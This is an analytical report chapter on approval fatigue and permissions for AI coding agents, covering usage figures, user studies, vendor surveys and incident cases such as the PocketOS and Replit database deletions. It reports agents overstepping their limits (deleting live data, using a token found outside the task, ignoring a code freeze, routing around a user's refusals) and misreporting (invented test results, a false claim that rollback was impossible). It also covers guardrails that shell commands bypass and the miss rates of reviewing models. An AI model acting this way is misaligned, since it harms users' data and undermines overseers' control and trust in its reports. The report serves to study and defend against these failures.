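The PRUDENTIA experiments assumed an ideal reviewer, but the person who answers an approval prompt is usually in the middle of other work. Approval fatigue is the tendency to give each request less attention as the number of requests grows. The evidence about it comes from vendors' usage records, academic studies, and surveys by companies that sell security products.

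### Clicking through as an economic choice

Reading a permission request takes attention now, while the loss it might prevent is rare and often falls on someone else. In a hypothetical company, a developer's time costs $60 an hour and she needs eight seconds to read a request and work out what it would do, so each reading costs about 13 cents. One request in 10,000 is dangerous and would cause $5,000 of damage. If she catches every dangerous request, each reading prevents an average of 50 cents of damage, nearly four times what it costs.

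The developer has less reason to read a prompt than her employer would like, which is a form of moral hazard. If she would bear a tenth of the damage, for example by spending a weekend on repairs, reading a prompt saves her only 5 cents. Near a deadline, the eight seconds it takes may be worth much more to her than that.

Reading prompts may not be worthwhile even for the employer if it rarely catches dangerous requests. A tired developer who would catch only one in five prevents an average of 10 cents of damage per prompt by reading, which is less than the reading costs.

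Suppose the company could remove 80 of every 100 requests, all of them harmless. The proportion of dangerous requests would then be five times as high, and reading each remaining request carefully would prevent an average of $2.50 of damage. The developer's own share of that damage would be 25 cents, so she too would have a reason to read it.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published two figures relevant to approval fatigue. By default, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file or running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox in which the agent can run commands without asking, but can write only in its working directory and connect only to approved servers.

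Anthropic reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but it didn't publish the number of users, the period or the kind of work. Developers whose projects need many outside servers would probably see a smaller reduction. The figure counts prompts, so it doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

The other figure is that users approve 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this figure without describing the sample or method, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* attributes it to telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. That would mean refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the two figures cover comparable users and requests.

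A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve carelessly. In the hypothetical company, a developer who judged every request perfectly would still approve 99.99% of them, because almost all are harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It contrasts the 3% of prompts that users refuse with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that they reject. This shows that users are willing to refuse, but they reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design. The comparison can't show how many dangerous commands they approve.

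Users' settings are better evidence that many find the prompts too burdensome. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. It also found that 62% had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Some of these users may have been working on disposable machines, where bypassing permissions can be reasonable.

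People who approve more may also supervise in other ways. According to Anthropic, experienced users let actions run automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch the direction of the work instead of checking each step. This can catch an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong module but is less useful against a deletion that takes a second.

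### A dangerous command among routine ones

Researchers can only find out whether people approve carelessly by showing them something they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

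Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic compared their decisions with those of auto mode, a setting in which another model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts. This is fairly direct evidence of fatigue, although testers who saw that many prompts may have differed from the others, such as by working faster.

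The testers also had less reason to read carefully than someone whose own database was at risk, because the code wasn't theirs and they would not have borne any of the damage. The 13.6% figure may therefore be too low for people working on their own systems, but we can't tell from the study by how much. Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

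Auto mode did somewhat worse in an earlier test on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had tried to take a dangerous action beyond what an employee had authorised. Auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Auto mode also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

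Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose the mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse.

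Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because auto mode lets customers give its agents longer tasks. The company reports that team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although busier developers may have been more likely to adopt it. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans and stopped charging those users for the reviewing model's extra computation. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

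### How developers describe their decisions

Usage records show what people clicked but not why. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether they recognised the patterns from the interviews. All of them used AI agents, and 107 survey respondents answered the questions about permissions.

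Of the 107 respondents, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped paying attention because the requests kept looking similar, and another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

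Some people almost completely stopped reviewing the agent's work when they were under pressure to deliver. An interviewee with three hours to finish a task said, "I'm not going to read anything," and would let the agent generate the code, test it and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. A deadline leaves less time to read each request but doesn't reduce the possible damage, so a company that sets tighter deadlines may make its approval prompts less effective even if permissions stay the same.

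The practitioners focused their limited attention on requests that seemed risky. About 77% checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain more privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. About 82% were more willing to grant a permission if the agent worked in an isolated environment, and 81% if the access had clear limits. In addition, 62% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full administrator rights on a machine.

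Interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action. One was wary of letting an agent delete files, preferred to do it personally, and relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts show whether and how an action can be reversed. Vendors could then save their strongest warnings for irreversible actions. YoloFS applies a similar idea by holding file changes until the user accepts them.

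This approach doesn't fully address the risks of letting an agent read data. Of the respondents, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. As with YoloFS, undoing changes can't take back a leaked secret. Refusing to share sensitive data helps prevent leaks, but neither that nor read-only access protects an agent from planted instructions.

Permission to act also leaves open how far the agent should go. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another refused several of an agent's requests during a debugging session. The agent then stopped asking and found another way to continue, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. They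 also warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just have been tired or in a hurry.

The study relies on self-reports, and some of the answers are somewhat inconsistent. For example, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented. The percentages are useful as hints about what influences developers, but not as estimates of how often developers in general make each choice.

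### Rules that people write in advance

People who tire of deciding case by case could instead make a few decisions beforehand, while they have time to think. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

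One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It allowed eight and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

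| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. After adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points below that of automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

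The rules offered little protection because most of them referred the decision back to the participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Participants approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions that the "ask" rules referred to them, while only 15 excessive actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The day's tasks never required reading private information, so a "never" rule for it would have had no drawback, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one. Participants didn't know in advance what the day would involve, so it was understandable that most didn't rule it out.

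It isn't clear why this group approved so many of the actions it saw. One possible reason is that people who chose "never" didn't see prompts for those actions, which left more permissive people to answer them. That can't be the full explanation, because the group as a whole let 60% of excessive actions go ahead, compared with 40% for people who approved each action. Some participants may have felt that their rules had already made them safe. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling was a poor indicator of how much they blocked.

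Automated review didn't add protection either. The reviewing model flagged every excessive action, but it referred them to participants, who approved nearly half. A reviewer that only passes warnings to a person is limited by how carefully that person reads them. Claude Code's auto mode instead blocks a risky action and lets the agent look for another route before falling back on the user.

People's earlier statements didn't reliably predict what they did either. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle various actions. In 56 cases, a participant had said the assistant should never take an excessive action but then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. When the prompt appeared, participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. This is a reason to be cautious when developers say in a survey that they would never share sensitive data.

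Yan's experiment has important limits. Participants received $10 for about 11 minutes' work, and nothing they approved had real consequences. Yan counted an action as "excessive" if the task hadn't called for it, even though the participant might have welcomed it. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of the group asked to approve each action agreed. Some people in the rules group joined later, when Yan was recruiting only for that group, but the gap between the two groups was similar in the original random sample, at 25 percentage points.

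### The choices that products offer

People can grant only the kinds of access that a product lets them choose. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems, nearly all from research papers, that let individual users set permissions for agents. It compares them with five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. The researchers found papers by starting with influential work and following its citations. They tested the commercial agents in May and June 2026 by setting permissions and observing what the agents then did.

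The proposals had three main aims. Twelve tried to reduce the effort of setting permissions, 11 defined permissions in a formal language, and 12 enforced them predictably, through ordinary code or by asking the user. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

The commercial agents mostly gave users either frequent prompts or review by a language model that users could barely see or control. In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although that tool was set to "Needs approval". The only other settings were to always allow the tool or to block it. Michael and Roesner found no way inside the Claude Cowork app to permanently withdraw its access to a folder. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser, so it could open Gmail there without the approval that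 chat mode required.

This makes it harder to blame broad access on users alone. If people can only choose between constant interruptions and allowing everything, many will allow everything even if they would prefer something in between. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. Codex offered a clearer choice, since its automated review was off by default and users who turned it on could turn it off again. However, the review applied to every tool in the session.

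Michael and Roesner examined agents from two companies. They could only observe the products from outside, and the products change quickly. Microsoft, which sells its own AI agents, partly funded the work through gifts, and the US National Science Foundation also supported it.

This shortage of options seems to extend beyond two companies. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during work, and 14 let users write rules. They argue that none of these methods combines strong protection with little effort. They also point out that clicking "always allow" widens an agent's access, while nothing in these products systematically narrows it again. Access can therefore grow over months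 without anyone deciding that the agent should have so much.

### Surveys from companies that sell security

Surveys of companies reach more organisations than academic interviews do, and they suggest that broad access is common. 1Password, which sells password managers and tools for controlling access, surveyed 1,000 staff and reported that 71% said agents could reach sensitive data. It also reported that 40% of developers gave agents persistent access, which doesn't expire when a task ends. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body partly funded by security vendors, found that 74% of respondents granted agents excess privileges.

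Illumio sells software that divides networks into zones so that an intruder can't move freely between them. In its survey of 1,100 people, 62% said their organisation had deployed agents before safeguards were in place. This fits the economic explanation for weak containment, but the same answer could come from a company that started with a harmless trial or from one that connected an agent to its payment system.

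Cequence, which sells protection for the interfaces that programs and agents use to reach a company's systems, commissioned the research firm EMA to survey 202 people. Of these, 65% said they had seen agents act outside their intended scope, and 29.2% of that group reported a measurable impact. Those reporting an impact were about 19% of everyone surveyed, or some 38 people. Even if the 202 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 25%.

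IBM, which sells security software and consulting, publishes an annual report on data breaches. The 2025 edition covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group said they lacked proper access controls for AI. This does not establish that poor controls lead to breaches, because it leaves out how many of the other organisations also lacked them. If that figure were also 97%, the report would show no connection. The question also covered AI systems in general, many of which are not agents.

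Each of these organisations sells protection against the problem it measured, or depends on members who do. This can affect which questions a survey includes and which answers its sponsor publicises, though it doesn't make the numbers false. What counts as "excess" access is also partly a matter of opinion. One manager may use the word for any permission an agent hasn't used this month, and another only for access that no task could require.

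Self-reports are more useful for describing what organisations do than for explaining what caused their losses. Respondents may not know everything an agent can reach, especially if one credential gives access to another, and they may not know about undetected leaks. Asking the same person about both access and harm also biases the answers, because someone who has just dealt with an incident is more likely to decide that the agent had too much access.

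The number of agents a company uses can also produce a misleading connection between excess access and incidents. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, however much access it has. A company with 50 agents would have about a 39% chance of at least one incident, compared with 5% for a company with five. The company with 50 would also be more likely to have given at least one agent too much access. A survey could then find eight times as many incidents among companies that grant excess access, even though the access made no difference.

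A company could test the effect more directly by giving randomly chosen teams narrower credentials for the same kind of work, then comparing losses per agent and the time spent waiting for access. Serious losses are rare, so the test would need to include many teams or run for a long time.

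## Incident reports of agents that destroyed data

Most evidence about real losses comes from people describing accidents afterward. Their reports can show which permissions, defaults and mistakes led to the damage. Surveys and laboratory tests mostly leave out these details.

### A collection of 290 reports

Before designing YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub issues supplied 205 of them, social media 31, product forums 25, blog posts 18, and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws, 11. The reports cover 13 harnesses. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

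The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, where somebody suffered confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, where somebody demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. The researchers coded 100 reports by hand to define their labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

Across the 207 incidents and exploits, agents overwrote files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Each percentage excludes reports without the relevant information.

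In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. It affected system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%. Confining agents to the project folder would have prevented much of this, but some tasks need files outside it. For example, package managers write to shared folders, and many programs read their user's settings. In the remaining cases, the harm stayed inside the project, where even a well-confined coding agent usually needs write access.

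In 40% of the cases with a reported recovery outcome, the user could not fully undo the damage. In 23% the user lost everything affected, and in 17% the user lost part of it, such as work not yet saved in version control. Recovery was easy in 31% of cases and took substantial effort in 29%. The same mistake can therefore take a few seconds to fix or destroy several years of documents, depending on whether an undamaged copy exists.

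Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% apparently never did. In 68% of the cases that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it made false statements, such as invented test results or recovery steps.

### Causes in the model, the harness and the user

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports. The counts overlap, because one report can have several causes.

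| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | Guardrails failed (147); fixed rules didn't suit the work (130) |
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); instructions not followed (56); prompt injection (21) |
| User | 105 | Approved everything automatically (80); prompt didn't reveal the effect (31) |

Many of the model's wrong actions were the right kind of action on too large a scale. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. Other wrong actions came from small technical mistakes. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also shorthand for the user's home directory on many systems. The agent did not mark the character as literal, so it deleted the home directory instead.

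In 28 of the 56 reports of agents not following instructions, the instruction was no longer in the model's context. Harnesses shorten long sessions to fit the context window, which can remove a rule the user gave at the start. A more obedient model wouldn't solve this by itself. Prompt injection contributed to only 21 of the 290 reports (about 7%), so most of the reported misuse needed no attacker.

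The most common guardrail failure, found in 77 reports, was that the harness applied its rules to its own file tools but not to shell commands. An agent that was blocked from opening a file with the reading tool could still print it from the command line. Some harnesses also filter shell commands, but they check a command's wording and not its effect, so a filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop a short Python program from deleting them.

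Sandboxes could block legitimate tests and builds, and the harness then offered to rerun the command without protection. Repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off. Even with the sandbox on, agents could still delete any project file they could write to.

One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The protection stayed off after the cleanup, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In other cases, users approved requests they had no practical way to judge. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

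The harness's large share is probably due in part to the 83 weaknesses, which are mostly useful as evidence about products' defences. The counts also don't show which defence would have prevented the most harm. They add up to 491 for 290 reports, so many reports involve more than one of the three, and changing any one of them might have prevented the harm.

### Why public reports can't give a rate

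Researchers cannot use public reports alone to estimate how often agents destroy data. They would also need to know how many sessions ended without damage and what share of the damage people report.

Zhong and colleagues' collection has 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot, but these counts can't establish which product is more dangerous, because they also depend on how much people use each product and what share of losses they report. Suppose one company's agents run a million sessions, another's run 100,000, and each company's agents destroy data 100 times. If users of the first product report one loss in ten, because it has a busy public issue tracker, and users of the second report one in twenty, the first will have ten public reports and the second five. The first would look twice as dangerous, although its agents destroy data only a tenth as often per session.

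Dramatic losses also attract more attention. Stories such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* spread widely, but few people write about a deleted file that they restored in a minute, so the 40% figure for incomplete recovery is probably too high. Silent leaks have the opposite effect, because people can't report harm they haven't discovered.

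The collection also lacks a comparison group of agents that had the same access and did no harm. It therefore can't show that confining agents to projects would reduce harm by 42%, the share of cases that reached beyond the project. Some confined agents would have done other damage inside the project. Individual reports are more useful for reconstructing how a particular loss happened, especially when more than one party has described it.

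### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its database, which PocketOS kept on Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He blames both Railway and Cursor, the company that makes the agent's harness. Railway published its own account the following week, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the central facts.

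The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database's contents), although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do this, it needed a token for Railway's programming interface, or API, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, and that volume held the live data. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. PocketOS could no longer see the volume's backups either.

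This was privilege escalation without an attacker. PocketOS intended the agent to work on staging, but the agent could act on the live database as soon as it could read the file with the token.

Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's payment system kept billing firms that had joined in the previous three months, although their accounts were missing from the restored database.

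Crane had been waiting for 30 hours when he wrote his post, which press coverage often describes incorrectly as a 30-hour outage. By then, his customers were working again with large gaps in their data, and Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. The missing data came back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, ABC News, 2026).

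Cooper told ABC that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. If so, it took most of the two days to reach someone who could start the recovery. It isn't clear when Cooper understood the problem. In his post, Crane quotes an early reply from Cooper but later complains that Cooper hadn't responded publicly. After the recovery, Crane praised Cooper for acting as soon as he found out.

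### Where the two accounts differ

Crane and Railway disagree about how much choice PocketOS had over its token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab answers that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

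Railway's developer guide, *Public API*, supports Abdelwahab on this point. An account token works on everything its owner can use, while a project token works in a single environment, such as staging. But Crane is right that customers could choose only where a token worked, not what it could do there. Months after the deletion, a customer asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a forum thread started by dimau, and was told that Railway didn't have one. PocketOS could have used project tokens to keep its staging and live systems apart, but a token for the live system might still have been able to delete that system's volume.

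They also describe the backups differently. Crane says Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume destroyed both. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate copies offsite in case of disaster. The recovery proves that at least one usable copy survived, but it doesn't show which one Railway used.

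Customers had little reason to expect such a copy, because Railway's documentation warned in February 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane complains that this warning was easy to miss, but a company that read it would have known to keep another copy elsewhere.

### What the agent's "confession" is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken the rules it was given. Crane presents this reply as a written confession, and it became the most widely quoted part of the story.

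The agent's explanation is not evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. That conversation already contained the deletion, the rules and an angry question, so an apology that listed every broken rule would fit whether or not the stated reasons had played any part. Zhong and colleagues' reports of invented test results are another reason not to take an agent's account of its own work on trust.

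Parts of the reply can be checked against other records. The session log should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, and Crane says the rules it mentioned match those in Cursor's prompt and his own project. Such records can't confirm the claim about guessing. A better test of that claim would be to restart the session many times from just before the deletion and change one thing, such as labelling the volume as live data. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes such a test.

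Railway carried out the agent's request because the token was valid, regardless of why the agent sent it. Crane likewise argues that instructions to a model are only advisory, and that the token system and the API should enforce the limits.

### Who gained from each choice, and who paid

The loss hurt PocketOS, the rental firms that depended on it, and drivers who came to collect their cars. A wider group benefited from the choices that made the loss possible.

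Railway benefited from tokens that worked for every operation because it didn't have to sort its API into separate permissions or explain them to customers, and existing scripts kept working. PocketOS benefited too, since it could create a token without studying what each job required. Other customers had already seen the risk. In the thread *API Token Read Only Access*, which mariocodesforfun started months before the deletion, a customer asked whether Railway offered read-only access. One reply suggested inviting a separate user with a restricted role, because a token should inherit its user's access. This would have limited what an agent could do, but each customer would have had to set up and maintain an extra account.

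Keeping the token in a file meant PocketOS didn't have to fetch it each time someone changed a domain. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. This is plausible, but it also means PocketOS was relying on a credential it had not checked. The rental firms bore much of the consequence but had no say in where PocketOS kept its tokens, so the risk was an externality for them and their customers.

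Cursor benefited from an agent that could work with few interruptions. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six harnesses, Cursor was the only one whose built-in tools could both read and write files outside the project without user approval. It is unclear whether this mattered at PocketOS, because neither account says whether the file containing the token was outside the project or whether Cursor asked anyone before it ran the deletion command. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

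Immediate deletion suited automated scripts, which often rely on a request taking effect as soon as it is sent. It also spared Railway from storing data that customers had asked it to remove. But when people deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, they could recover it for 48 hours. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, apparently from Railway staff, confirms that this grace period existed before the incident. Programs that deleted volumes using a token had no such grace period. This was tolerable while most of them were scripts that somebody had written and tested, but an agent composes its requests as it works.

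Tying backups to the volume made them cheap and convenient. According to Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, each backup stores only the data unique to it, and customers pay only for that data. These backups work well after a bad software update, when the volume still exists, but do little if the volume itself is deleted.

A customer had described this danger without mentioning AI. In the thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny explained that they often wiped test volumes and feared accidentally wiping the live one and losing its backups too. Another user replied that protecting the backups didn't seem possible, and the thread is now closed. A tired person could therefore have triggered this weakness, but an agent that could find a token and use it within seconds made it more dangerous.

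### What Railway changed

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and Abdelwahab announced the change four days after the incident. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, attributes the change to the agent's deletion of a live database. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups.

The direct cost of such a delay is small. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month for bucket storage, its file storage service. At that price, keeping a deleted 100-gigabyte database for 48 hours would cost about 10 cents, or about a dollar if volume storage cost ten times as much. Engineers had to change the API, and customers who want data deleted immediately must now wait, but nobody has to approve more prompts or predict what an agent will need.

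The API probably lacked a delay because Railway had little to gain from changing an old part of it while the risk was only theoretical and the losses would fall mainly on customers. The money saved on storage is a poor explanation. Crane's post, which had more than 6.8 million views within days, gave Railway a strong reason to act. Cooper said the improvements under discussion with Crane were already in development, so the publicity may have affected their timing more than their content.

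Railway has been slower to introduce narrower tokens. It would have to decide which permission each operation needs, and customers would have to choose permissions for each job and change them when the job changed. Similarly, in the experiments on containment, letting people undo an agent's changes took less work than predicting the access it would need.

A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed immediately, but about one in six users in Zhong and colleagues' reports noticed only later or never. A company that lost a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon might not notice until Monday, after the 48 hours had passed. A delay also doesn't help if an agent leaks data or alters records without deleting the volume. For altered records, Railway offers a service that can restore a database to an earlier moment, if the customer turned it on beforehand.

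Railway still warns in its guide that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and it recommends that customers export the database on a schedule. Keeping three weeks of daily 10-gigabyte copies would cost $3.15 a month in Railway's bucket storage, plus upload charges. The larger burden is the time needed to write the script and test that the copies can be restored. Storing the copies with another provider would be safer, since an account token may give access to everything the customer keeps on Railway.

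Railway also encourages customers to give agents access through tools designed for them. Its MCP server uses short-lived tokens, and customers choose which projects each agent can reach. Abdelwahab claims that the server's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post from before the PocketOS deletion, the customer johanstivenrengifo says that Railway's own built-in agent replaced a database with an empty one when asked only to analyse a connection error. Nobody has publicly verified this account. Abdelwahab says that the built-in agent holds destructive changes for the user to review.

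### A code freeze that nothing enforced

A similar loss occurred in July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, on Replit, a service where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run business software companies, was trying out Replit and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

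Lemkin imposed the freeze only by telling the agent not to make changes, so it still had permission to make them. A freeze enforced from outside the model would have removed the agent's write access to the live database until he restored it. Unlike the agent at PocketOS, which had to find a credential that nobody had meant it to use, the Replit agent already had access to the live data because its development work and the live application shared a database.

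That arrangement let a beginner describe an application and put it online without learning why professional teams keep test data and live data apart. Replit benefited from a product that was easier to start using, while users took on a risk that beginners were unlikely to recognise.

As at PocketOS, a mistaken belief about recovery made matters worse. The agent told Lemkin that Replit couldn't roll the database back. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Someone who had trusted the agent might have abandoned recoverable data, or overwritten it while rebuilding the database by hand.

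Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Masad also said the company was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything, and noted that users could already restore a whole project with one click.

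The separation slows some work because a developer has to move changes from the test database to the live one separately. But it protects the live data even if the model fails to follow an instruction, as long as the agent has no other way to reach that data. Leaving a token for the live database in a file the agent can read would recreate the conditions at PocketOS.

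## Incident reports of agents and credentials taken over by attackers

The agents at PocketOS and Replit caused damage by accident. Attackers, however, look for damage they can profit from, so giving an agent more access can make an attack more likely as well as more harmful.

### What an attack is worth

An attacker's expected profit from one target is the chance of success times the value of what the target can reach, minus the cost of the attack. Suppose ten groups of criminals could attack a company, and an attack would cost them $5,000, $15,000 and so on up to $95,000. If each could expect to take $20,000, only two groups would profit. If the company then let its agent read twice as much valuable data, each group could expect to take $40,000, and four would profit. The company's expected loss would be four times as high, because twice as many groups would attack and each would expect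 to take twice as much.

If the chance of failure stayed fixed while exposure rose, the expression from Darapaneni and colleagues would predict only a doubling here. The increase depends on the attackers' costs. If an attack cost every group $50,000, the extra data would attract none of them.

Stored credentials make a target more valuable because each one can give access to another system. They can also make an attack easier, since a thief with a working token doesn't need to trick a model.

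Identical installations matter because an attacker can develop a method once and use it many times:

Attacker's profit = N × (p × V − c) − F

- N is the number of installations the attacker tries.
- p is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- V is the value to the attacker of one success.
- c is the cost of each attempt.
- F is the one-off cost of developing the attack.

A hypothetical attack costs $50,000 to develop and $10 per attempt, succeeds 5% of the time and earns $1,000 per success. Each attempt earns $40 on average after its cost, so an attacker who tries once per installation needs 1,250 installations to break even. The attacker loses $30,000 with 500 installations and makes $350,000 with 10,000.

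If narrower permissions cut the value of each success to $200, an attempt would earn $10 on average, exactly what it costs. The attacker could never recover the $50,000, however many installations there were. But one user who narrows an agent's permissions makes almost no difference to the attacker's total. The attack would stay profitable until 8,750 of 10,000 users had narrowed their agents' permissions, and the other 1,250 would then be safer without having done anything. A vendor could narrow permissions on most installations at once by changing a default.

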